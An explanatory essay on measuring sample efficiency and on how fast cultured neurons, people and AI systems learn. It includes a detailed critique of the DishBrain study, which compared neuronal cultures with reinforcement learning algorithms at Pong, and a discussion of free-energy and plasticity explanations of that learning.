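# Comparing how efficiently brains, cultured neurons and AI systems learn, and what the comparison can tell a forecaster

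## What it means to say that one system learns faster than another

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance at a task. Machine learning researchers use it mainly to compare algorithms, but they and their critics also use it to compare AI systems with people, brain tissue and sheets of neurons in a dish. The living learners often need less experience, sometimes by a factor of thousands or more. Some people infer from these gaps that AI is still far from human ability, and others infer that much better learning algorithms remain to be discovered. Both inferences depend on what the comparison counts.

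*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reported that cultured neurons beat three standard learning algorithms at a simplified version of the video game Pong when each learner had about 70 rallies. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay, says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems have needed vastly more. The same essay estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading language model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

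A sample is one unit of experience with a task. The unit may be a rally, an hour or a word, so a claim about sample efficiency means little until its author names the unit.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve is a plot of performance against experience. The idea goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the term from there to machine learning, where it has a stricter meaning. Give a learning algorithm A a training set Sₙ of n examples, and let R be the error rate of the result on examples it has not met. The learning curve is the average of R over many training sets of the same size:

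error(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ]

The definition requires new examples because a learner that has memorised its training set makes no errors on it but may still fail on examples it has not seen. For a game-playing learner, the horizontal axis usually counts frames, actions or episodes (an episode is one complete run of a task, such as one Pong rally), and the vertical axis gives the score.

One can compare how fast two systems learn by measuring either how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of performance or what level each reaches after a fixed amount of experience. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, takes the first approach and defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. Dorner argues that needing twice as many samples for the same score clearly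 means half the efficiency, whereas nobody can say whether twice the score means twice the skill.

An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on these choices. Learners A and B practise returning a ball, and both return one in five at first.

| Episodes of practice | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A, balls returned | 20% | 40% | 60% | 64% | 65% | 65% |
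| Learner B, balls returned | 20% | 22% | 30% | 45% | 70% | 99% |

After 50 episodes, A's success rate is twice B's. By 500 episodes, A has not improved for 300 episodes, while B misses one ball in a hundred. Counting the episodes each system needs to reach a given success rate doesn't settle the comparison either, because the result depends on the rate chosen. With straight lines between the points, A reaches 30% after 5 episodes and B after 50, a tenfold advantage for A. At 60%, A's advantage is about threefold (50 episodes against 160). At 65%, B is slightly ahead (180 against 200), and at 70% there is no ratio because A never reaches that rate.

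A common remedy is the area under the learning curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds up the strips between successive measurements m at times t:

area = Σ ½(mₖ + mₖ₊₁)(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

The area under the learning curve, divided by the length of the run, is the average performance during learning. Over 200 episodes A averages 59% and B 44%, although B is by then the better player. Over 500 episodes the averages are 63% and 68%, and someone who saw only those two numbers would guess that A and B were rather similar learners. Viering and Loog object to the measure because it treats all amounts of experience as equally likely to matter and hides where the curves cross.

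Learning curves often cross, at least among the classifiers that researchers have studied most. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with decision trees, which are more flexible. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. Curves can also change direction or pace. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found in *LCDB 1.1* that about 14% of the curves in a large database depart significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. Some get worse with more data, and some improve abruptly. These results come from classifying rows of tables, and the rates may not apply to games. But the curves in the Pong comparison also crossed, since the algorithms overtook the neurons when the researchers let them train for tens of thousands of rallies.

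The choice of threshold also affects estimates of progress. Dorner measured how fast sample efficiency improved on Atari games up to 2020, and found a doubling time of 11 months when the threshold was an early algorithm's score and 18 months when it was the score of a later, stronger one. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 44-fold at the first rate and about 10-fold at the second. Part of the problem is that low and high thresholds test different abilities. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that time to threshold can measure either generalisation or mastery, depending on where the threshold is set.

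In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) asks that different kinds of learner be compared at a fixed threshold that all of them can reach. In the example above, that rules out 70% but allows any threshold up to 65%. Depending on which threshold is chosen, either A has a tenfold lead or B has a slight one, so the safest thing to publish is both curves.

### Four things to divide by

Learning uses elapsed time, computation, and energy or money as well as experience. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), another survey, notes that researchers measure "time to threshold" in processor time, clock time, episodes or actions, and these measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

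Task experience is the right thing to count when it is limited, for example because robots break, cars crash, or few patients have a rare disease. Even then, the unit can mislead. If an agent acts on every fourth frame of a game, researchers can report the same play as 400,000 frames or as 100,000 actions.

Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for a result, and more hardware usually shortens it. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that spreading the work over many processors cut the training time for programs that play Atari games from about 10 hours to about 20 minutes, with no loss of accuracy. This thirtyfold speedup does not show a gain in sample efficiency.

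Researchers can compare algorithms that ran on different machines by measuring computation, counted in arithmetic operations. This measure also helps them estimate what a larger training run would need. It is less useful for comparisons with brains or cultured neurons, because neuroscientists have no agreed way to count a neuron's operations.

The energy and money a system needs to learn need not fall in proportion to the time it takes. Dorner reports that in an image recognition contest, a single entry cut the time to reach a fixed accuracy by a factor of 808 in under a year, but cut the cost by a factor of only a little over nine. Khajehnejad and colleagues state that biological systems use far less power than the computers that run machine learning, but they concede that a direct comparison is difficult and offer no measurement. The result of such a measurement would depend heavily on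 whether it covered the cells alone or also the incubator, the recording chip and the computer that runs the game.

Two Atari players from Dorner's survey show how far the rankings can diverge. DQN, the algorithm that made such games a standard test in 2015, trained on 200 million frames per game in 9.5 days. MuZero, from 2019, went through 20 billion frames in 12 hours, on tens of specialised processors. MuZero's run took a nineteenth of the time and a hundred times the experience. (These are totals for whole training runs, and MuZero ended up much the stronger player, so they do not give the price of equal skill.)

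A neuronal culture is a layer of living neurons on an electrode chip. Its cells fire, and the connections between them change, at the pace of their own chemistry, so an experimenter can't double its speed or make a thousand copies of it. In the Pong experiments, the game had to run at the pace of the tissue, with the computer reading the cells' activity and returning new stimulation within about 5 milliseconds. After each miss, the culture received four seconds of random stimulation and then rested for four seconds. An average culture played 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the stimulation and rest after misses took up roughly nine of the twenty minutes.

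A simulated agent has no such limit. Its game is a program that can advance as soon as the agent has chosen an action, and many copies can run side by side. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a set of simulated robot tasks, trains agents at roughly 76,000 to 140,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. The paper plots the same training runs against both steps and clock time. On the clock-time plot, each curve starts flat because the computer is still compiling the program and learning has not begun. *PlayTrain* (2026) averages 1.07 million agent steps a second over 24 simple games. A player that picks 15 actions a second makes 18,000 choices in 20 minutes; at PlayTrain's average rate, simulated agents make that many in about a sixtieth of a second.

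Researchers sometimes convert samples into hours of play to make them easier to picture. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts 200 million frames to 38.5 days at the console's normal speed, and 100 billion frames to 52.7 years. These figures measure the system's experience, not the time training took, so they can be compared with a human's hours of practice only if those hours also measure experience.

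*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the Pong study, describes the comparison as "time-matched". The researchers gave each algorithm 70 episodes on an ordinary quad-core processor, then stretched each run to 20 minutes on the graph. This matched the learners on the number of rallies. To match them on time, the researchers would have had to let the algorithms play for 20 minutes at whatever speed the processor allowed.

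### Reward, priors and earlier training

Most of the machines in these comparisons learn to play by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that the designer has attached to outcomes: in Pong, +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss would do. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for a little less:

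return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ slightly below 1

Reward tends to come late and carry little information. If the ball needs 40 steps to cross the screen, the agent makes 40 moves, gets back one number, and has to work out which moves mattered. Over many rallies the useful moves stand out from the accidental ones, which is one reason an agent that starts from nothing needs so many. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and its weights begin as random numbers unless someone has already trained it. Some agents also learn to predict the environment, and use the predictions to plan or to practise on simulated experience. This model-based learning can greatly reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs, but it uses more computation for each sample.

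How much experience a learner needs depends heavily on its priors. A prior here is anything a learner brings to a task that shapes what it learns, whether it comes from evolution, earlier life, previous training or the designer. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior's effect on learning is easy to calculate.

Suppose a button in an unfamiliar game follows one of 1,024 possible rules. The true rule predicts every outcome with certainty, and each wrong rule gives a probability of one half to whatever outcome occurs. By Bayes' theorem, each press doubles the odds on the true rule, because that rule gave the outcome twice the probability that the wrong rules did. A learner stops when it is 95% sure or more, which means odds of at least 19 to 1.

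A novice spreads its belief evenly and starts at odds of 1 to 1,023. After 14 presses the odds are about 16 to 1, and the fifteenth takes them past the bar. A veteran of similar games gives half its belief to the true rule, so it starts at 1 to 1 and needs five presses. A misled learner, whose prior gives the true rule a one-in-a-million chance, needs 25. Judged by button presses alone, the veteran is three times as sample-efficient as the novice and five times as efficient as the misled learner, but all three apply the same learning rule without error. Each doubling of the starting odds saves one observation, so prior knowledge and data can substitute for each other.

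Chollet builds a definition of intelligence on that exchange. A developer can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, so skill alone reveals little about the learner. Chollet therefore equates intelligence with the efficiency of acquiring skill over a range of tasks, relative to priors, experience and the difficulty of generalising. In outline, each task contributes

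skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when good behaviour in the test differs a lot from the simplest behaviour that would have sufficed in training. Chollet measures both priors and experience by how much they shorten the program still needed to solve the task, so the two share a unit. The formula is hard to use because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program. Chollet also calls a full measurement of prior knowledge impractical, and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar.

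When measuring how efficiently a brain learns, Chollet would correct for inherited knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist when they are out of sight, but not for inherited learning strategies, which he considers part of the intelligence being measured. He grants that the line between the two is subjective, since knowledge itself makes new skills easier to acquire. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, though it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. Accounting for priors and experience is useful whether or not intelligence reduces to efficiency.

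Comparisons of learning speed most often go wrong in how they count pretraining, the training of a model on large general data before it meets the task being measured. The survey on curriculum learning distinguishes two conventions. Under "weak transfer" the researcher counts only practice on the new task, while under "strong transfer" the researcher also counts earlier training. The teenage driver has 20 hours under weak transfer. Strong transfer adds about 93,000 more, for sixteen years of prior life at 16 waking hours a day. A language model that picks up an invented notation from three examples in its prompt has used three samples under weak transfer and trillions of tokens under strong transfer. Mixing the conventions, by counting the model's pretraining but not the human's childhood, can inflate a ratio by several orders of magnitude.

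Some gaps remain even when earlier experience is counted. *The data black hole at the center of AI* includes the human driver's sixteen years of life before learning to drive, and still puts the driver ahead of self-driving systems by at least three to four orders of magnitude. The essay does not specify a unit, but if it is hours, self-driving systems would have needed roughly 100 million to a billion of them.

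Forecasters care about sample efficiency because, as Dorner argues, it limits how soon AI can take on work in the physical world, where experience is slow and expensive to collect. They also use the gap between brains and machines when estimating how much the algorithms can still improve. The gap may matter much less where data is cheap, since a company can train a model very inefficiently and spread the cost over billions of uses.

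## Cultured neurons against reinforcement learning at Pong

The best-known comparison between living neurons and learning algorithms began with an experiment at Cortical Labs, a biotechnology company in Melbourne. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) described DishBrain, a system that connects a neuronal culture to a one-player game of Pong, in which the player slides a paddle along one wall of a box to return a bouncing ball. An overlapping group of researchers then compared the cultures' scores with those of three reinforcement learning algorithms.

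### How DishBrain works

The researchers used cortical cells from two sources, mouse embryos and human stem cells. They spread roughly 800,000 to a million cells over a chip with about 26,000 electrodes, where the cells grew into a connected layer. Mouse cells were ready to play after about ten days, and most of the human cells after about eighty. The chip can record from 1,024 electrodes at a time, and the software runs the game in a loop:

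1. **Ball position.** The computer sends pulses through one of eight electrodes. The choice of electrode encodes how far the ball is above or below the paddle. The pulse rate encodes distance, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.
2. **Paddle movement.** Every 10 milliseconds, the computer counts the electrical spikes in two sets of "motor regions". If one set is more active the paddle moves up, and if the other is, it moves down.
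3. **After a hit.** All eight electrodes fire together for a tenth of a second, in the same pattern every time.
4. **After a miss.** The electrodes fire at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the usual voltage. After a pause, a new ball sets off in a random direction.

The idea of using random stimulation comes from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. According to the theory, any self-organising system acts to make its sensory input less surprising. If that holds for a layer of neurons, the culture should settle into firing patterns that return the ball, because that is the only way it can avoid the random stimulation.

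The researchers did not arrange the cells for Pong, but they did adjust the game to work better with them. In the first of three pilot rounds, the input showed only the ball's position along the paddle's wall. In the second, a selection algorithm tried several layouts of the motor regions and favoured those that produced longer rallies. The third used the layout the algorithm had chosen most often and added the pulse rate to the input. Rallies in the third round were significantly longer than in either of the other two. The software also rescaled the activity of the motor regions, because a culture that had grown unevenly would otherwise drive the paddle straight to one end.

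In the pilots, some of the computer's own pulses also leaked into the recordings and registered as neural activity. The researchers suspected that this was helping dishes without neurons to score, so they changed the software to ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

### How well the cultures played

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15 on hits per rally, "aces" (first serves that the paddle missed) and long rallies (more than three hits in a row). Their main experiment had 138 sessions with 11 human-cell cultures and 101 with 9 mouse-cell cultures. The three controls were dishes of nutrient medium without cells (80 sessions), living cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation (42), and a simulated paddle driven by random noise (38).

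Both kinds of culture improved on all three measures, and none of the controls did. The average scores appear only in a plot, and the text gives only statistical tests. The size of the improvement can still be calculated by dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of sessions, which gives the average change in standard deviations of that change.

| Change from first 5 to last 15 minutes | Human cells | Mouse cells |
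|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | up 0.89 | up 0.61 |
| Aces | down 0.51 | down 0.27 |
| Long rallies | up 0.88 | up 0.55 |

If the changes follow a bell curve, 0.89 means that about four sessions in five showed some improvement, and 0.27 means that about three in five did. These effects are respectable for noisy tissue, but the level of play was low, and four hits in a row counted as a long rally.

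The comparison with the controls is more mixed. During the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture made more hits per rally than every control. Human-cell cultures also had fewer aces than every control, but mouse-cell cultures did not have significantly fewer than the dishes without cells. The paper reports the long-rally results inconsistently. According to the main text, human-cell cultures outperformed only the random paddle, but according to a figure caption, they outperformed all three controls.

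The human-cell cultures also began badly, making fewer hits per rally in the first 5 minutes than the random paddle or the dishes without cells. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells were at first controlling the paddle unhelpfully, or perhaps exploring. Either way, part of their improvement only brought them up to the level of chance.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. One group of cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses. For a second group, all stimulation paused after a miss, and a hit brought no feedback. For a third group, the ball bounced on after a miss, so the cultures kept receiving signals about its position but a miss had no consequences. Only the first group improved significantly during a session. The second group did better than the third, which is some evidence that the interruption and random restart matter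 as well as the noise.

Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement in the cultures' play from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

### The contest with three algorithms

*Biological Neurons vs Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 conference paper, made an early version of this comparison. The fuller version by Khajehnejad and colleagues, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in 2025, covers 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells. It compared the cells with three algorithms: DQN, which learns to estimate how much reward each move will bring; A2C, in which one part of the network picks moves and another estimates how promising the situation is; and PPO, a relative of A2C that limits how far each update can change the policy. The researchers trained each algorithm 150 times from different random starting weights, for 70 episodes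 a run, and scaled each run to 20 minutes on the graph. A long rally now meant three or more hits.

Each algorithm played with three kinds of input. The first was an image of 40 by 40 pixels. The second was four numbers giving the positions of the ball and the two ends of the paddle. The third imitated the cultures' input by giving the ball's height as one of eight zones and its distance as a number from 4 to 40.

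Pairing two kinds of culture with three algorithms gives six comparisons for each input. The table shows how many of these the cultures won by a statistically significant margin in the last 15 minutes.

| Input to the algorithms | Hits per rally | Aces | Long rallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Paddle and ball | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ball only | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 (A2C beat the human cells) |

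The cultures beat the algorithms in every pairwise comparison of hits per rally. For long rallies, most comparisons showed no clear difference, and one favoured an algorithm. The paper states that the cultures outperformed the algorithms on all three measures, which is true of the plotted averages but not of most of the pairwise tests for aces and long rallies.

The case for the result is stronger than the p-values alone suggest. The cultures had eight crude input channels, while the algorithms could receive 1,600 pixels. The cells lay at random over motor regions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so each culture had to find its own way of producing useful activity. Khajehnejad and colleagues also tuned the algorithms, searching over learning rates, batch sizes (how many past moves the algorithm learns from at once) and, for DQN, the size of the memory of past moves. They reported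 the best settings they found. They also tried larger batches and, for DQN, extra layers, and the conclusions did not change.

Seventy episodes were too few to show that the algorithms could learn the game. When the researchers let them play on for 11,000 episodes with image input, all three learned it. That many episodes would take about 53 hours at the cultures' pace.

Khajehnejad and colleagues found that correlations between recording sites changed from the first two minutes of play to the last two, while those in resting cultures did not change significantly. This fits the idea that the cultures were reorganising as they learned. But the resting cultures received no stimulation, and their sessions lasted 10 minutes instead of 20, so stimulation and time could account for some of the difference.

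The authors' stated aim was modest: to find out whether biological systems of this kind deserve further study. They also write that nobody should find the result surprising, since reinforcement learning is well known to need a lot of data. (Three of the preprint's authors, including its senior author, had been employed or contracted by Cortical Labs, and the senior author holds shares in the company.)

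### What the algorithms could see

The weakest part of the comparison is the input. DishBrain gave each culture the ball's position relative to the paddle. That is almost the whole solution to Pong, because a player who knows the ball is above the paddle should move up. None of the algorithms got this information in such a direct form.

In the ball-only version, which was designed to be as close as possible to the cultures' input, the eight zones divide the height of the playing field. The algorithm received the ball's zone but not the position of its own paddle, so the best rule it could learn was a crude one, such as going up when the ball is high and down when it is low.

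The paddle-and-ball version has a different gap, because the researchers fed the algorithm only the change in each of the four numbers since the previous frame. The algorithm could tell how fast the ball and paddle were moving, but not where either of them was. With the actual positions, even a network without hidden layers, the kind used here, could represent a good rule: subtract the paddle's height from the ball's and move according to the sign. It can't represent that rule with the changes alone, and extra layers would not recover the positions.

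The image version also used the difference between two frames. The ball shows up in this difference because it is always moving, but a stationary paddle cancels out. The paper reports that all the algorithms did worse when given a stack of four ordinary frames instead.

Khajehnejad and colleagues interpret the three inputs as a test of whether too much information hurt the algorithms' performance. They conclude that long inputs were not the problem, because the algorithms did worse with the two short inputs than with the image. The missing paddle and missing positions explain this pattern at least as well.

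### How much 70 rallies can teach

The choice of algorithms also matters. The 2025 version describes A2C and PPO as "optimized for sample efficiency", which overstates their efficiency, since both discard each batch of experience soon after learning from it. DQN reuses its experience, but the paper notes DQN's reputation for low sample efficiency. It uses these three algorithms because of their record of success in games. It names model-based learning as a route to higher efficiency but leaves it to future work, so the result compares neurons with three popular algorithms from 2015 to 2017, not with the most data-efficient methods available in 2025. Tuning even an old algorithm to learn more from each frame can change its ranking, as researchers found with Atari games.

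The preprint's pseudocode shows how often each algorithm learns. DQN adjusts its network after every frame, A2C after every five frames, and PPO after every 32, going over each batch several times. If an episode lasted 100 frames, for illustration, 70 episodes would give DQN 7,000 adjustments, A2C about 1,400, and PPO about 220 batches. These are small numbers for a network that starts from random weights and has to learn to detect the ball from pixels. The researchers tried 5, 8 and 10 passes over each batch for PPO, but they list no comparable setting for DQN or A2C. Making more adjustments per frame would have been an obvious thing to try with DQN, because it keeps its old experience, data was scarce and computation was plentiful.

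DQN also makes some of its moves at random to explore, and its scores include those moves because they come from training. The researchers' table of tested settings doesn't list the rate of random moves. These moves hardly matter over tens of thousands of episodes, because a programmer can reduce the rate as the agent improves, but they could take up much of a 70-episode run.

The learners were matched on the number of rallies, but not on the number of paddle moves. An average rally in the dish lasted about 9 seconds, excluding the stimulation and rest after each miss. The game updated a hundred times a second, so the culture's activity could move the paddle about 900 times per rally, or 65,000 times in a session. If the algorithms' episodes lasted 100 frames, they made 7,000 moves. The algorithms' true total could be higher or lower, but a claim about efficiency per rally does not also apply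 to efficiency per move.

To estimate how much a very simple learner could get out of 70 rallies, we can use a lookup table with eight rows, one for each of DishBrain's input electrodes, and two columns, for up and down. Each time the ball reaches the paddle's wall, the learner records which row was active, which way it last moved, and whether it hit the ball. If the right move leads to a hit 70% of the time and the wrong move 30%, a learner that picks at random would average one hit per rally. It would therefore get 70 hits and 70 misses in 70 rallies, or about nine outcomes for each of the table's sixteen entries.

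After nine tries of each move, the learner would pick the better one about 96% of the time, against 50% at the start. If the moves mattered less, with hit rates of 60% and 40%, it would still do so about 80% of the time. This invented example makes learning easier by treating a single move as decisive and assuming that the learner visits all the rows equally often. Still, the arithmetic suggests that 70 rallies contain plenty of information for learning to aim a paddle, if someone has already reduced the game to eight situations and two moves. The eight situations are a prior in the sense of the previous section. DishBrain's designers gave the cultures this prior, but the algorithms that played from images did not have it.

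Khajehnejad and colleagues tested a learner similar to this one. In the supplement to the preprint, they describe a simulated agent based on active inference, the branch of the free energy principle that deals with action. The agent keeps a table that links each situation to three moves (up, down and stay). The table covers 2,368 situations, one for each combination of 37 ball distances, 8 ball heights and 8 paddle positions. The agent updates the table based on its most recent moves and how quickly it reaches a reward.

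A version that remembered its last seven moves played about as well as the human-cell cultures, and in some respects better. It was the only artificial player that those cultures did not significantly outperform in relative improvement. A version that remembered only three moves did not significantly improve. The authors rightly stress this sensitivity to settings and the agent's higher power consumption. But the agent ran on an ordinary computer, and its performance is hard to reconcile with the last sentence of the journal article, which describes learning of this kind as "unachievable by current silicon-based approaches alone".

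*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) describes another simulated agent that learned a DishBrain-style game within 512 time steps and without any reward. It learned so fast partly because its designers gave it precise beliefs about how one state of the game leads to the next, so it only had to learn what it would observe in each state.

### Low starts and repeated sessions

The human-cell cultures' largest advantage was in relative improvement, the percentage by which hits rose from the first 5 minutes to the last 15. A player that starts lower shows a larger relative improvement for the same final score. In an invented example, going from 0.8 hits per rally to 1.2 is a 50% improvement, while going from 1.0 to 1.2 is a 20% improvement. The human-cell cultures did start low. In the first 5 minutes, A2C and PPO made significantly more hits than the cultures when given paddle-and-ball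 input, and all three algorithms had more long rallies than the cultures when given either of the shorter inputs. The cultures' lead in hits per rally at the end is better evidence in their favor because it does not depend on where they started.

The comparison also involved fewer cultures than networks. Each of an algorithm's 150 runs began with a fresh network, and the 2025 article describes these runs as resembling 150 different cultures. Its analysis of neural activity draws on 24 cultures, which produced 262 sessions of play, or about eleven each. Sessions in the same dish share the same cells, in the same positions over the electrodes. Kagan and colleagues found that this matters a great deal, since cultures whose activity was too lopsided never played better than the controls.

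The tests in the 2022 paper treat each session as an independent learner. For hits per rally in human-cell cultures, the reported test statistic (10.44) and p-value (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹) match a calculation with 138 independent sessions, not 11 cultures. Suppose, as a worst case, that every culture contributed equally and that all sessions from one culture improved by exactly the same amount. The statistic for human cells would then fall to about 2.9, with a p-value near 0.015. The statistic for mouse cells would fall to about 1.8, with a p-value near 0.10, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The correct figures must lie between these and the published ones. A stricter analysis would probably still find learning in the human-cell cultures, but the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. The same problem affects the comparison with the algorithms if it used the same kind of test.

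Many of the cultures had also played in earlier sessions, while each algorithm started untrained. This experience may not have helped the cultures much, because they seemed to relearn the game every session. Using only each culture's first session would remove this difference, but the sample would be much smaller.

The finding is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Cultured neurons got measurably better at a simplified Pong within about 70 rallies when they received the game in a convenient form, while three general-purpose algorithms with less convenient inputs mostly did not. This is good evidence that the tissue can adapt quickly, but weak evidence about the limits of learning algorithms, because a small table-based agent kept up with the cultures.

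### Five minutes, ninety minutes and "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues reported "apparent learning within five minutes", and popular accounts of the early results described a race in which neurons learned Pong in five minutes and AI took ninety. The five-minute figure partly reflects the analysis, which compared the first 5 minutes with the rest of the session. The average was higher over the later 15 minutes, but that doesn't show when the improvement happened.

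The ninety minutes are harder to interpret, because an algorithm's training time depends on the hardware. The two times should also measure progress to the same level of play. Five minutes is when the cultures had supposedly begun to improve, which isn't comparable to the time an algorithm takes to play well. The cultures played about 17 rallies in five minutes.

Scientists objected more loudly to the paper's vocabulary. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote that the paper had led to a wave of favourable media coverage and a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Two of the letter's 30 authors wrote it, and the other 28 are listed as signers who commented on the text.

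The original paper had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require that the cells feel anything. In the same issue of *Neuron*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that this was a technical usage, common in work on the free energy principle, and that they had meant to give the word a more modest meaning. They denied overselling their work. They pointed out that earlier authors had collected at least 71 definitions of "intelligence", and said their own use of the word agreed with many of them. They accepted that their introduction had left out some earlier research that the critics named, and proposed that papers in the field include glossaries until researchers agree on standard terms.

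The exchange was mostly about what to call the cultures' behaviour, and the reply contains no new data or analysis of the game. A reader can reject both words and still accept that hits per rally went up. Using "sentience" did have a drawback, though, because many readers take it to mean the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a later article on whether machines could be conscious, avoids the term because it is too easily confused, and cites the DishBrain papers as examples of the word's weaker sense.

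## Reward signals and the question of which part learns

In the Pong comparison, the algorithms and the cultures played roughly the same game, but each algorithm had a numerical reward to maximise, while each culture received random pulses after a miss.

A programmer can attach a reward to any outcome. Cart-pole, a standard test for control systems, has a pole hinged to a cart that slides left and right. *Engineering Spiking Neurons Using Threshold Switching Devices for High-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* describes the usual version, in which a program earns one point for every step the pole stays up. *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons* uses a version in which the program must first swing the pole upright, and the reward depends on the height of the pole's tip. The program earns something for raising the pole halfway, so it gets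 useful feedback long before it can balance the pole. If the programmer reversed the sign of the reward, the same training would teach the program to drop the pole.

A neuron culture cannot receive a reward as a number. In animals, dopamine from deeper brain regions helps to signal reward, but a dish of cortical cells lacks those regions. Experimenters therefore need a physical stimulus that changes the cells, and a schedule for delivering it that makes the changes tend to improve performance. In 2001 the neuroscientists Shahaf and Marom used the end of stimulation as the signal. They stimulated a culture until it produced the response they wanted, then stopped.

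### Why random pulses might work as a penalty

DishBrain's designers took their signal from the free energy principle. The theory treats a system as if it had a model that gives each possible input o a probability p(o). The surprise of an input is −log p(o), so unlikely inputs are more surprising. Free energy is a quantity that can never be smaller than the surprise:

F = −log p(o) + D

D measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of its input are from the best beliefs it could hold given that input. D is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. A system can lower F by improving its beliefs, which shrinks D and makes later inputs easier to predict, or by acting so that its inputs become less surprising.

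Learning cannot make random pulses more predictable. If each of eight electrodes is equally likely to fire next, every pulse carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, however much the culture has learned. A pulse predicted with 99% probability carries about 0.015 bits. Kagan and colleagues therefore expected the cultures to reduce surprise through action, by returning the ball.

The theory specifies what a system minimises, but not how any connection between neurons has to change. A simpler explanation starts from the connections. Many synapses follow a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If neuron A fires just before neuron B, the connection from A to B gets stronger, and if A fires just after B, it gets weaker.

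Suppose pulses keep arriving at neuron A, A sometimes makes B fire, and B's firing causes the equipment to stop the pulses. A fired just before B, so the connection from A to B strengthens. Firing just after B would weaken the connection, but A is unlikely to do that once the pulses have stopped. If B's firing instead starts the pulses, A fires just after B and the connection weakens. Over many repetitions, the network does more of what ends stimulation and less of what starts it, without predicting anything. *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (2016) proposed this mechanism, and *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) describes how it accounts for Shahaf and Marom's result.

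The two explanations overlap. In *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019), simulated networks of up to 100 neurons learned to predict a stimulus and suppress their response to it, using only spike-timing plasticity. The same rule can apparently produce both avoidance and prediction. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a critical essay on Cortical Labs' work, offers another explanation based on plasticity. Plasticity strengthens regular patterns, and random pulses contain none, so a network should drift towards activity that brings more orderly input. According to the essay, this is much the same as reducing uncertainty, described at the level of the mechanism.

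The accounts do differ on whether cultures avoid surprise or avoid stimulation as such. DishBrain's standard feedback can't settle this, because the signals after hits and misses also differ in pulse rate, duration and voltage. A cleaner experiment would keep play the same and change only what follows a miss:

| After a miss | If cultures avoid surprise | If cultures avoid stimulation |
|---|---|---|
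| Random pulses | They learn to hit | They learn to hit |
| As many pulses, in one fixed pattern | They improve little once the pattern is familiar | They learn to hit |
| Silence | Depends on how predictable the silence and restart are | They learn to miss |

In Kagan and colleagues' second experiment, the cultures that received only silence after a miss came close to the last of these conditions. They still outplayed the cultures whose misses had no consequences. This is only weak evidence against pure stimulation avoidance, because the ball also restarted in a random direction after each pause.

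*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* tested the theory more directly. The researchers stimulated rat neurons through 32 electrodes, in patterns generated by two hidden sources, and confirmed some of the theory's qualitative predictions about the cells' responses, their plasticity and the effects of drugs. But the cells could not influence the stimulation they received, so the experiment tested the theory's claims about perception but not its claims about action, which DishBrain depends on.

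### Mouse organoids and an automatic coach

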